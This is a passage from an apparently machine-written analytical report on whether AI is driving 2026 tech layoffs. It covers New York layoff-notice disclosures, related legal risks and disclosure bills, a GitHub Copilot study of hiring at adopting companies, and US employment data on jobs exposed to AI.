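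A company can also cite AI in public and leave the box empty without lying in either place. The follow-up question is about technologies the employer has implemented, which fits layoffs where AI has replaced workers. An employer that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work later has nothing to select from the list. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centres is buying technology, but automation hasn't eliminated those jobs. The question fits even less well when the layoffs are a response to competitive pressure, since the AI belongs to a rival. Atlassian, which told staff it was cutting jobs partly to invest in AI, could honestly have left the box empty.

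Public claims about AI were also less common than the argument implies, at least among large companies. Only a small number of S&P 500 companies had explicitly mentioned AI when discussing large layoffs, according to Goldman Sachs' *There are growing signs of weakness in the US job market*. Most spoke of streamlining or restructuring, so they had made no public claim about AI that their layoff notices could contradict.

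New York's layoff notices are not well suited to studying tech layoffs. Most of the largest tech companies are based on the West Coast, and the notices cover retailers, hospitals and banks as well as software companies.

A New York employer that had replaced a whole department with software and wanted to say so could easily have reported it on the form, but apparently none did. This makes widespread, openly acknowledged replacement of workers by AI unlikely in New York in 2025. It also fits the evidence from Salesforce, where AI replaced fewer people than the headlines suggested. It is weak evidence of relabelling, because showing that would require comparing what the same company told investors and the state about the same layoff.

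### Legal risks of giving the wrong reason

Companies that exaggerate AI's role in a layoff risk misleading investors. If a company says software replaced 500 people when it laid them off because it lost a large customer, shareholders may think the business is healthier than it is. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, told SHRM that companies "can face serious repercussions" if financial regulators think they have misled investors (Bracewell, 2026). He added that employees usually know how much AI their employer uses, so they may notice an exaggeration before a regulator does.

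Regulators have already acted on exaggerated claims about AI, though not about layoffs. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI in the services they sold.

A false reason can also help an employee who sues for discrimination. In a typical case, the employer gives a lawful reason for the dismissal and the employee tries to show that it was a pretext. Proving the reason false doesn't prove discrimination, but a jury may infer it. In Cole Schotz's *Layoff Two-Step Underscores AI’s Limitations*, the employment lawyer Marissa Mastroianni describes how refilling a job creates this legal risk. An employee who is told that AI has eliminated her position, and sees it advertised two months later, will wonder why the company really dismissed her. If the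 company laid off everyone in a job category and rehired only people under 40, the older employees may have an age-discrimination claim.

Federal law lets an employer give less than 60 days' notice of layoffs when it could not have foreseen the circumstances. Mastroianni warned that if the employer refills the jobs within months, that could also cast doubt on its claim to this exception. Companies can reduce the risk with severance agreements in which employees give up the right to sue.

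Mastroianni knew of no landmark ruling on these questions but expected many more lawsuits. Neither of the best-known current cases depends on whether AI was the true reason for job cuts. The Meta employees' lawsuit is about how the company chose whom to lay off, and the litigation against Workday, a maker of human-resources software, is about whether a vendor can be liable for its software's wrong decisions.

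These risks give companies a reason to explain layoffs vaguely. "Restructuring" or "economic circumstances" is true of almost any layoff, so it is hard to disprove. A company that credits AI in its results but leaves the AI box empty on its New York notice creates two records that a plaintiff's lawyer can compare. As more states add such questions, some companies may make fewer public claims about AI, even when those claims are true.

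### Proposals for better disclosure

Several bills would replace the checkbox or extend the idea beyond New York. The table gives each bill's status and shows which routes from AI to a job cut it would likely reveal if employers answered honestly.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Routes it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June; no reported decision by the governor | Substitution, including unfilled jobs |
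| New York AI workforce impact transparency act (S8928) | Sent to a Senate committee in January | Substitution |
| New York automation displacement protection act | Introduced; still a proposal in May | Substitution, in detail |
| California SB 951 | Signed in September; takes effect in July 2027 | Mainly substitution |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In effect since October | Substitution, perhaps some anticipation |
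| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Pending in the Senate and House | Mainly substitution |

The AI Labor Information Act is the furthest along of New York's bills. The Senate gave it final passage on 4 June (Bloomberg Law, *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring*, 2026). It would apply to businesses operating in the state that have more than 50 employees or are publicly traded. Every March, they would have to estimate how many people they had displaced, hired or decided not to replace "due in full or in part to use of artificial intelligence" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the labor law*, 2026). A company that failed to report would have 90 days to correct the failure before facing a fine of up to $500 a day.

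Counting unfilled jobs would be an improvement, because layoff notices and announcements capture them poorly. But the words "in part" leave room for different answers. In the earlier example, Tillbrook's assistant does the work of 30 people, and the assistant's computing bill leads the company to cut 100 jobs. Tillbrook could defend an answer of 30 or 100, depending on whether paying for AI counts as using it. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected that employers' answers would be inconsistent because, outside clear cases such as support chatbots, most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them directly.

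The bill would also do little to expose relabelling by a particular company. It requires the state to publish totals by industry, region and company size, so outsiders could not check one employer's report against its press releases. The sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, removed an earlier version's tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. The tax would have given those companies a strong reason to report that they had replaced no one.

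Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on the bill. In late November, Smith Moses' bill-tracking page, *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*, showed no action by her. She had just vetoed a bill requiring warnings that AI output may be inaccurate, calling it inflexible (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Part of her objection was about free speech, so the veto is weak evidence of what she will do with this bill.

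New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8928* (2026) would write the AI question into the state's layoff-notice law, which would settle whether employers must answer it. The bill covers technology that has "replaced or materially altered the duties of affected employees", so it excludes most layoffs made in anticipation of AI or to free up money for it. Employers would also have to estimate the percentage of positions affected, according to BillTrack50, which is more useful than a tick that is the same for five jobs or 500.

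The Automation Displacement Protection Act would produce the best evidence of substitution, because employers would have to list the tasks they were automating and name the AI supplier. Investigators could then check whether the software did those tasks. But an employer that admitted to displacing workers would owe them 90 days of continued work, equivalent pay or retraining, and wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. Employers would have good reason to describe a borderline case as ordinary restructuring.

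California's law matters more for tech because so many tech companies are there. It requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, and the state must publish a summary every quarter. An earlier version would have required 90 days' notice and covered smaller layoffs, but the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed kept the old thresholds, penalties and 60-day notice period, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The federal bill would require companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor when layoffs were related to AI, according to Giella. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026.

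None of these measures is designed to identify cuts made to pay for AI, or cuts made because a rival's AI is taking customers. A form could do so with separate questions about whether software already does the work, when the employer expects it to, and whether the savings will go to AI spending. It could also require the employer to report a year later how many of the jobs it has refilled. That number would be easier to check than a stated reason, and it would reveal some of the cuts in which AI never took over the work.

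## GitHub Copilot: a measured effect on hiring and layoffs

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code as programmers type and answers their questions about it. Most evidence on AI and layoffs comes from what companies say about themselves, but Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, measured changes in hiring and departures at companies that bought Copilot. Hiring fell, mainly for junior programmers, and they detected no rise in departures.

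The sample is 5,414 companies based in the Americas and Europe, which together employ 38% of US programmers. The data run from January 2021 to June 2025. The average company is 47 years old and has about 8,300 employees. The companies span many industries, and only a quarter are in information technology.

Microsoft owns GitHub and employs one of the authors, Eleanor Dillon. The other, Lindsey Raymond of MIT, acknowledges support from a Microsoft Research fellowship. The finding that employers hired less without laying people off suits Microsoft, which sells Copilot to them, though a steep fall in junior hiring isn't good publicity. The customer records come from GitHub, so other researchers can't easily repeat the work.

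### Why comparing users with non-users fails

The obvious way to measure Copilot's effect on jobs is to compare companies that bought it with companies that didn't. Raymond and Dillon did this and found conflicting evidence on whether AI destroys or creates jobs. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, technical hiring at the companies that went on to buy Copilot fell by about 10% relative to the others, while their technical headcount rose by about 7%. Technical workers here are people who build, test, run or secure software and computer systems.

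Neither number is strong evidence of Copilot's effect. The companies that later bought it had hired unusually fast in 2021, so their hiring could drop more, and most of the people they had hired still worked there. Technical hiring across the sample had also been falling since March 2022, ten months before the business version of Copilot went on sale.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

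All the companies in the study already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a platform for storing and reviewing code that is not itself an AI tool. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff have to approve a new coding assistant before programmers can install it, and getting them all to look at a new product takes effort. They already review the company's GitHub contract together about once a year.

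GitHub had scheduled these reviews before it launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. A company with a review that February had an easy chance to consider Copilot months before a company with a review in November. The review date affected when a company was likely to buy Copilot, but there is little reason to think it affected how many engineers the company would otherwise have hired. This makes it possible to compare companies that had reached their review with companies still waiting for theirs.

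The early and late groups were similar in industry, hiring rates and mix of staff. Companies in the early group were larger because GitHub's salespeople had pursued the biggest customers at the start of the year. Allowing for different trends by company size and industry barely changed the results.

The reviews increased adoption. In the months before a review, about 4% of the companies that didn't yet have Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. Four quarters after a review, it had raised the share of companies with Copilot by 21.5 percentage points.

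### From 55 hires a quarter to 51, and to 39

Before Copilot, the average company made about 55 technical hires a quarter. A year after a review, it made about 51, or 7% fewer than it would have made without the review. (The monthly data give 7.6%.)

That average includes companies that would have bought Copilot without the review and companies that still hadn't bought it after the review. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot use, the whole fall came from the 21.5% of companies that adopted Copilot because of the review, so the fall at those companies must have been much larger than the average.

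Raymond and Dillon calculate the fall in hiring with natural logarithms. Dividing the average fall, 0.073, by the effect on adoption, 0.215, gives 0.340, which means that hiring drops to 71% of its earlier level (e^(−0.340) ≈ 0.71). So a company that adopted Copilot because of its review made 29% fewer technical hires, or about 39 a quarter instead of 55. The paper's introduction gives the effect on adoption as 20 points rather than 21.5, which would make the fall 31%.

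The 29% estimate is very uncertain. The table shows the estimates for companies four quarters after a review led them to adopt Copilot, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Outcome | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All technical hiring | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Hiring of junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Hiring of experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
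| Hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |
| Technical separations | +17% | −28% to +89% |

Every interval includes zero. The average effect of a review is more certain, because it doesn't also depend on the estimated effect on adoption. In the monthly data, the fall in technical hiring is statistically significant only in the eleventh and twelfth months after the review. It is reasonable to conclude that Copilot reduced hiring, but the exact size of the reduction is not reliable.

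Companies also had about 14% fewer technical jobs advertised a year after a review, and they took no longer to fill them. The 14% estimate is only weakly significant, but together these results suggest that companies wanted fewer people, not that they were struggling to find candidates with AI skills.

### Which jobs companies stopped filling

Junior software engineers account for much of the fall. To see why, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions from before Copilot and estimate how much of each job was writing, testing, explaining or fixing code. The share was 47% for software engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products.

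Hiring fell in junior jobs that involved a lot of coding, but it did not fall reliably more in the roles with the most coding overall, or in junior jobs as a whole. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four roles with the most coding and positive in all four others. Statistically, this pattern is stronger evidence than the 40% figure, and an ordinary hiring freeze would be unlikely to produce it.

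Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior programmers often get self-contained tasks that someone else has specified, which an assistant like Copilot can help a senior colleague finish without them. Experienced engineers also design systems, coordinate with other teams and take responsibility for the results. Companies became more selective about experienced engineers. Those they hired had about 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher.

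AI could have made it easier for companies to move technical jobs abroad by helping engineers in India understand an unfamiliar codebase. Raymond and Dillon found no shift of hiring towards India, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

### Tests for other explanations

A company might review its software contracts when it sets its annual budget, and then cut hiring for reasons unrelated to Copilot. To check this, Raymond and Dillon repeated their analysis as if each review had happened a year earlier, before companies could buy the business version of Copilot. They found no significant effect on technical hiring or separations.

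This placebo test is weaker than it sounds because the researchers could follow hiring for only two quarters after the pretended reviews, and the real effect took most of a year to become statistically significant. Technical hiring was about 3% lower two quarters after a pretended review and 5% lower two quarters after a real one, and neither figure is statistically different from zero. The researchers point out that a budget cut should reduce hiring soon after the review, while the fall they found was gradual.

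The test with accountants is more convincing. Nearly all the companies employ accountants, who don't use Copilot, and a company-wide hiring freeze would reduce accountant hiring too. Companies hired slightly more accountants after a review meeting, though the difference could be chance. GitHub's sales team had no other AI product to sell at these meetings, so Copilot is the most likely explanation for a fall limited to junior coding jobs.

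### How much of the hiring slump was Copilot

Technical hiring across all the companies in the study fell 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55 to 39 hires a quarter. This decline includes every cause, and it is only by coincidence that the figures match those for companies that adopted Copilot because of a review.

Raymond and Dillon estimate Copilot's share of this decline in three ways. They attribute 10% of it to Copilot when they apply the average effect of a review to every company, and 19% when they apply the larger effect only to the share of adopters that adopted because of a review. The estimate rises to 51% if they assume that every company that bought Copilot reduced its hiring by the same proportion.

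On these estimates, about half or more of the fall came from conditions that affected technical workers whether or not their company used Copilot. Raymond and Dillon list higher interest rates, the correction of pandemic overhiring and the tax rule on software development among the possible causes, but can't separate their effects. The 51% isn't a strict upper limit, because companies that adopted Copilot early may have cut hiring more than the companies used for the estimate. Still, a researcher who attributed the whole fall to AI would probably overstate its effect at least twofold. The same error is possible in studies that compare occupations by AI exposure.

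### Slower hiring instead of layoffs

The study counts separations, which include resignations as well as layoffs, so a fall in resignations could hide a rise in layoffs. After a review, the average company had 3% more technical separations than it would otherwise have had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results rule out an average rise of more than about 12%.

For the companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, the range is much wider, up to an 89% rise in departures. The average company has 823 technical workers. If they leave at the same rate as other staff, about 16 go in an ordinary month. Laying off a tenth of them over a year, roughly the proportion Meta cut in May 2026, would add about seven departures a month, a rise of 43%. The study provides no evidence that Copilot led to layoffs, but a 43% rise is well within the range, so it can't rule out fairly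 large layoffs at some companies.

Hiring 7.6% fewer people for a year would leave the average company with about 16 fewer technical workers, or 2% of the total. The estimated fall in total technical headcount was 1.6%, which is close to that but too small to distinguish from no change. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the hiring gap would have to last about two years before their method could detect its effect on headcount.

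Even so, slower hiring is a plausible first response to a tool like Copilot, because a company that leaves a job empty pays no severance and avoids frightening its remaining employees. A company that makes 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55 ends the year with 64 fewer people than it otherwise would have, or 8% of an average technical workforce, without laying anyone off.

How far a company can shrink this way depends on how many people leave. Suppose Tillbrook, the invented hotel-software company, has 200 engineers and a fifth of them leave each year, which is close to the average for all staff in the study. If an AI assistant lets 180 engineers do the work of 200, Tillbrook can hire 20 people that year instead of 40. But if a better tool lets 100 engineers do the work, Tillbrook would need about three years to shrink to that size, even if it stopped hiring. To get the savings sooner,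 it would have to lay people off.

If only 5% of Tillbrook's engineers left each year, as might happen in a slow job market, the company would need two years to shrink from 200 engineers to 180, even if it hired no one. It could then resort to layoffs in response to a small AI effect that it would normally handle by hiring less.

Neither Challenger's tally nor New York's layoff notices count unfilled jobs, so AI could be reducing employment more than either source shows, even if companies are exaggerating its role in the layoffs they announce. But a hiring freeze isn't proof of AI's influence. When Microsoft froze hiring in some of its main divisions in March 2026, The Information noted that it was not unusual for the company to slow hiring towards the end of its fiscal year.

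### Coding agents arrived after the data end

The study's main limit is that its data end in June 2025. In the period it covers, Copilot mostly completed code that a programmer had started and answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents can take on a whole task, change many files, run the tests and fix what fails. Anthropic began offering its agent, Claude Code, to companies in August 2025. In a later report on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

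Raymond and Dillon accept that agents could replace more work, including that of senior engineers. They also say that managers may have reduced hiring because they expected more from AI than it delivered, in which case some of the jobs could return. Their causal study is well designed, but it can't separate the effect of Copilot doing the work from the effect of managers expecting it to.

### Whether companies had AI ready to do the work

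Forrester claimed in a January 2026 press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature, tested AI application to fill the jobs. An analyst at the firm explained the basis for this claim in Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*. Every week, clients told the firm that their chief executive was replacing 20% of the staff with AI, and asked how to do it. When the analysts asked whether a suitable application was ready, nine times out of ten the client hadn't even started on one. The analyst concluded that most such layoffs were made for financial reasons and that AI was "just the scapegoat, at least today".

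This testimony is useful, but it doesn't come from a survey of companies that laid people off. Companies that already had a working application had less reason to ask Forrester how to replace their staff, so the nine-in-ten figure is probably too high for employers in general. The conclusion also goes too far, because a company without a ready application could still have laid people off in the expectation that AI would later do their work.

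In programming, the claim was soon out of date. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to translate Bun, a 535,496-line program for running JavaScript code, into another programming language. He supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once, some writing code and others looking for mistakes in it. After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed.

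Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That would have cost $900,000 at the $300,000 per job used earlier for Meta and Microsoft. Sumner has an interest in the story because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, but the result is in everyday use. The programmer Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

But the project replaced nobody. Sumner wrote "We never would've done that" about a year-long manual rewrite. The realistic alternative was to keep the old code and fix its bugs one at a time. The task also suited AI unusually well, because the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do and the tests could catch most mistakes. Few programming jobs come with such a complete specification, and hardly any jobs in recruiting or sales do.

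Anthropic has reported an even larger change in its own work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to an amended securities filing summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, the company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

The volume of code overstates how much more work people get done. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code in the second quarter as in 2024. But when Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff about their own output, the median estimate was only about four times as much. The jump from eight to 45 in a single quarter may also mean that the two figures count different code. Anthropic sells Claude and had applied in October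 to list its shares, so it has reasons to publicise impressive numbers. But even if the staff's lower estimate is right, Claude does a great deal of programming.

Together with Block's coding agent, these cases show that by mid-2026 a software company could buy AI that could do much of its programming, without first building its own application. Forrester's point is still stronger for other kinds of work, which made up a large part of the cuts at Block, Autodesk and Amazon.

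### Why capable AI need not lead to layoffs

Raymond and Dillon use a simple equation for how many workers a company needs in a given kind of job:

workers needed = (total tasks × share of tasks given to those workers) ÷ tasks each worker completes

Suppose 100 engineers each complete 10 tasks a month, for a total of 1,000. If AI raises this to 15 tasks each, the company needs only 67 engineers for the same work. But software is now cheaper to make, so the company may want more of it. With 1,200 tasks it needs 80 engineers, and with 1,500 it needs all 100. The Bun rewrite was an extra task that nobody would have attempted at the old cost. The improvement in AI is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't determine by itself how many jobs the company will cut.

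Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it makes up 47% of the job, as in the job descriptions that Raymond and Dillon analysed, and AI does 90% of the coding, AI takes over about 42% of the work. This is a rough estimate, because job descriptions don't record how people spend their time. Someone also has to check the AI's code, which uses up some of the time saved.

Sumner did the rewrite in May 2026 with a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. By the end of June, companies had announced 78% of the technology cuts counted through November. Managers decided on many of those cuts too early to have replaced anyone with the AI that Sumner used, although they may have relied on earlier models or expected better ones.

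Surveys of employers are consistent with this looser connection between capability and jobs. Companies of all sizes told S&P Global that AI was improving productivity, but its effects on employment were uneven. On balance, companies around the world expected their AI investment to reduce employment only slightly over the following year.

Repeating the Copilot study with newer data would be the most direct way to find out whether coding agents caused layoffs. Companies often buy AI agents through the same kind of scheduled contract review, so researchers could again compare early buyers with companies still waiting. They would need to count layoffs separately from resignations and include enough of the large tech companies that made the 2026 cuts.

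## What US employment data show about jobs exposed to AI

US tech companies announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026, or about 16,000 a month. Employers across the country laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in October, according to official data in webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026), and 1.7 million in July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Even if every announced tech cut became a layoff in the United States, tech companies would account for about 1% of the country's layoffs and discharges.

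National figures on layoffs and unemployment can't show whether AI caused the tech layoffs. They are more useful for testing the claim that AI is replacing workers across the economy.

### Why national figures can miss the tech layoffs

Ordinary changes in other industries can easily hide the tech cuts in national layoff data. Even if AI caused all 16,000 tech cuts a month, October's national layoffs would have been about 1,584,000 without it, which still rounds to 1.6 million. The national layoff rate was 1% of all jobs, near historic lows, as Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. Without those cuts, the rate would have been one hundredth of a percentage point lower. National layoffs in October were 324,000 lower than a year earlier, a change twenty times as large as the monthly tech cuts.

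The unemployment rate is no more sensitive. If everyone affected by the year's tech cuts had become and stayed unemployed, the rate would have been only about 0.1 percentage points higher. The rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to hiring. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, but the rate fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Tech companies announced about the same number of job cuts over eleven months.

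Over the year the labour force shrank by 1 million. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, thought employers were adding few jobs because most people who wanted work already had it. But some people may have given up looking, and they would no longer count as unemployed.

A much larger wave of layoffs would be visible in the data. If employers had dismissed 1% of US workers in a year because AI had replaced them, layoffs would have risen by about 130,000 a month, or 8%. The low layoff rate is good evidence that nothing on that scale has happened, but it would not show a slowdown in hiring.

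### What a finding of no effect excludes

Most researchers have looked for AI's effect by comparing occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, began in 2025 by examining the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. In an article for the think tank Brookings, its researchers explained that if tools like ChatGPT were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They found that the mix stayed mostly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch.

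The tech layoffs would barely change this measure. If 178,450 programmers had all become nurses, the occupational mix would have changed by about a tenth of a percentage point. The Budget Lab has since added a more direct comparison, using a weighted combination of less exposed occupations to estimate how exposed occupations would have fared without AI. It found no clear difference between that estimate and what happened through early 2026.

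"No clear difference" means the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so there could still be a real effect. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how large that effect could be, starting from workers' own reports. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. For the dates in the Budget Lab's comparison, the reported saving was 0.36 hours per hour of use.

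If employers cut staff by the full amount of time AI saves, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, employment would fall by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen also made their own version of the Budget Lab's comparison, using the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1% more in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, but the 95% interval runs from 5% less to 8% more.

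At the pessimistic end of that interval, employment falls by 0.39% for each 1% of working time spent with AI. Full conversion would mean a slightly smaller fall, 0.36%, so the survey isn't precise enough to rule it out. By these figures, full conversion would have reduced employment in exposed occupations by a little under 5% relative to the others.

The table gives the result for three versions of the comparison. Bharat Chandar, a Stanford economist, designed the one in the last row.

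| Comparison | Largest fall the data allow | Fall under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab method, 2022 to early 2026 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| The same, with the 2015–2019 trend removed | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar's method, late 2022 to early 2025 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Meng and Chen also used an employer survey to compare employment growth across 686 occupations. The resulting estimate would have to be more than twice as precise to rule out full conversion.

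A loss of 1.4% to 2.2% of US jobs would be 2.2 million to 3.5 million jobs. The studies that found no effect could therefore have missed a loss more than ten times as large as the year's tech cuts. They provide no evidence that such a loss occurred, since the best estimate is that exposed occupations grew slightly faster than others. They do rule out much larger effects, such as a 10% fall in exposed occupations relative to others, which would be far outside the interval.

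The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is narrow, and it depends on the strong assumptions that every occupation responds to AI in the same way and that nothing else made exposed occupations grow faster or slower. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing results. Their benchmark may be too low, because workers' reports of saved time leave out work that software does without them, such as when an AI support agent like Salesforce's answers a customer by itself.

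The job losses that executives predict would also be hard to detect in national data. In a survey that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, executives expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over three years. Applied to the roughly 159 million US payroll jobs, that would be 1.1 million jobs, or about 31,000 a month. That rate would be nearly twice that of the tech cuts but only 2% of monthly layoffs, and companies could make many of the reductions by not replacing people who leave.

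The survey's average expected cut of 0.7% is compatible with a few cuts as deep as Block's. Among equally large companies, if one in 50 cut 35% of its staff and the rest cut nobody, the average would be 0.7%.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Payroll records show a much clearer change among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which processes pay for companies employing more than 26 million US workers. Its main sample follows the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

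Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew about 10%. Employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data to July 2025, this gap was 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

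The 19% compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, so it can grow when young people move between the two, even if nobody loses work. If 100 young people work in each kind of job and ten move from exposed jobs to other jobs, exposed employment falls to 90 and other employment rises to 110. That is a shortfall of 18%, although everyone still has a job. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, so much of the gap reflects a change in which jobs young people hold.

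The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, which is also how they responded to GitHub Copilot. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, judging by records of Claude use. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the work. This pattern is more consistent with an effect of AI than with a general slump in office hiring.

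Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. This could mean that graduate jobs weakened for other reasons, or that AI is best at the kind of work graduates do. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence between exposed and other jobs began before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues also found in unemployment records.

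Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the later part of the decline, because the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. A correction of pandemic hiring doesn't fully explain the decline either, because exposed occupations had already returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs by November 2022 and have since fallen below it.

Young workers in exposed jobs fell behind in a similar way around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, according to separate work that Meng and Chen cite. Employers in a slump often stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone, so a similar gap can appear without AI. This explanation fits the most recent data less well, because the US economy was growing quickly in 2026. Evidence from Denmark gives a stronger reason to doubt that AI is behind the US pattern, because the early-career decline there was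 not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged employees to use AI.

If employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, unemployment among new graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting recent graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

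Both results can be right. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now manages a restaurant counts as employed in the household survey but isn't counted among workers in exposed jobs in the payroll data. The survey also includes far fewer young workers than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

### White-collar jobs and changing job descriptions

The US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005 to 2019 growth trend would predict, according to an estimate reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The estimate came from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in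 the first place".

A trend line can't show what caused a shortfall, and the researchers accept that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. April 2023 was also close to the end of that boom, so starting the comparison there makes later employment look weaker. Their finding on job advertisements is more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

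Finance has lost jobs too. Payrolls in finance and information together fell by an average of 28,000 a month in the first part of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tech, finance sectors in US losing 28,000 jobs monthly show AI impact* (2026). These sectors have adopted AI fastest, but the payroll figures alone don't show that AI caused the losses. In October, finance and insurance companies advertised 162,000 more openings than in September, and professional and business services companies advertised 108,000 more. These increases are weak evidence that employers still want people for such work, because they cover only one month.

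Companies may also keep a job and change what it involves. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to list the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge which tasks AI could speed up substantially. The average exposure of advertised jobs to AI fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising relatively fewer of the most exposed jobs, and 39% came from employers asking for tasks less exposed to AI within the same kinds of job. The rest came from the two changes together.

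For example, a support worker who once mainly reset passwords might now settle disputed refunds. Studies that give each occupation a fixed exposure score would still count the job as highly exposed and record no change, even if software had taken over half of the old work. But job postings describe what employers ask for, which isn't always what employees do. A slump in white-collar hiring for reasons other than AI would also have reduced the share of exposed jobs among new postings.

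### The companies that use AI most

Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, and Revelio Labs found that the companies that used AI most had increased their headcount by about 10%. If AI were replacing workers, those companies would seem the most likely to shrink.

But the heaviest users may have been growing anyway, as the later buyers of Copilot had been. Suppose one group of companies has booming sales and would have increased its staff by 15% without AI, while sales and staff at another group are flat. The booming companies have more money and more work, so they buy more AI, which lets them increase their staff by only 10%. AI has then reduced their job growth by a third, but someone comparing the two groups would see that the heaviest users grew more and conclude that AI creates jobs.

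The bias could also be in the opposite direction if struggling companies bought AI to cut costs. Comparing companies that had been growing at the same rate before they adopted AI would reduce this problem, though the companies could still differ in their plans.

Even a fair comparison between companies could miss jobs that AI destroys elsewhere. If a heavy AI user lowers its prices, wins customers from a rival and hires 10 people while the rival lays off 20, the AI user grows but the two companies together lose 10 jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list such spillovers among the problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters. The Ramp and Revelio finding is good evidence that companies can use a lot of AI and still grow. But it can't show how many people they would have employed without AI, and Ramp's growing customers may have little in common with Oracle.

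### Whether output per worker has sped up

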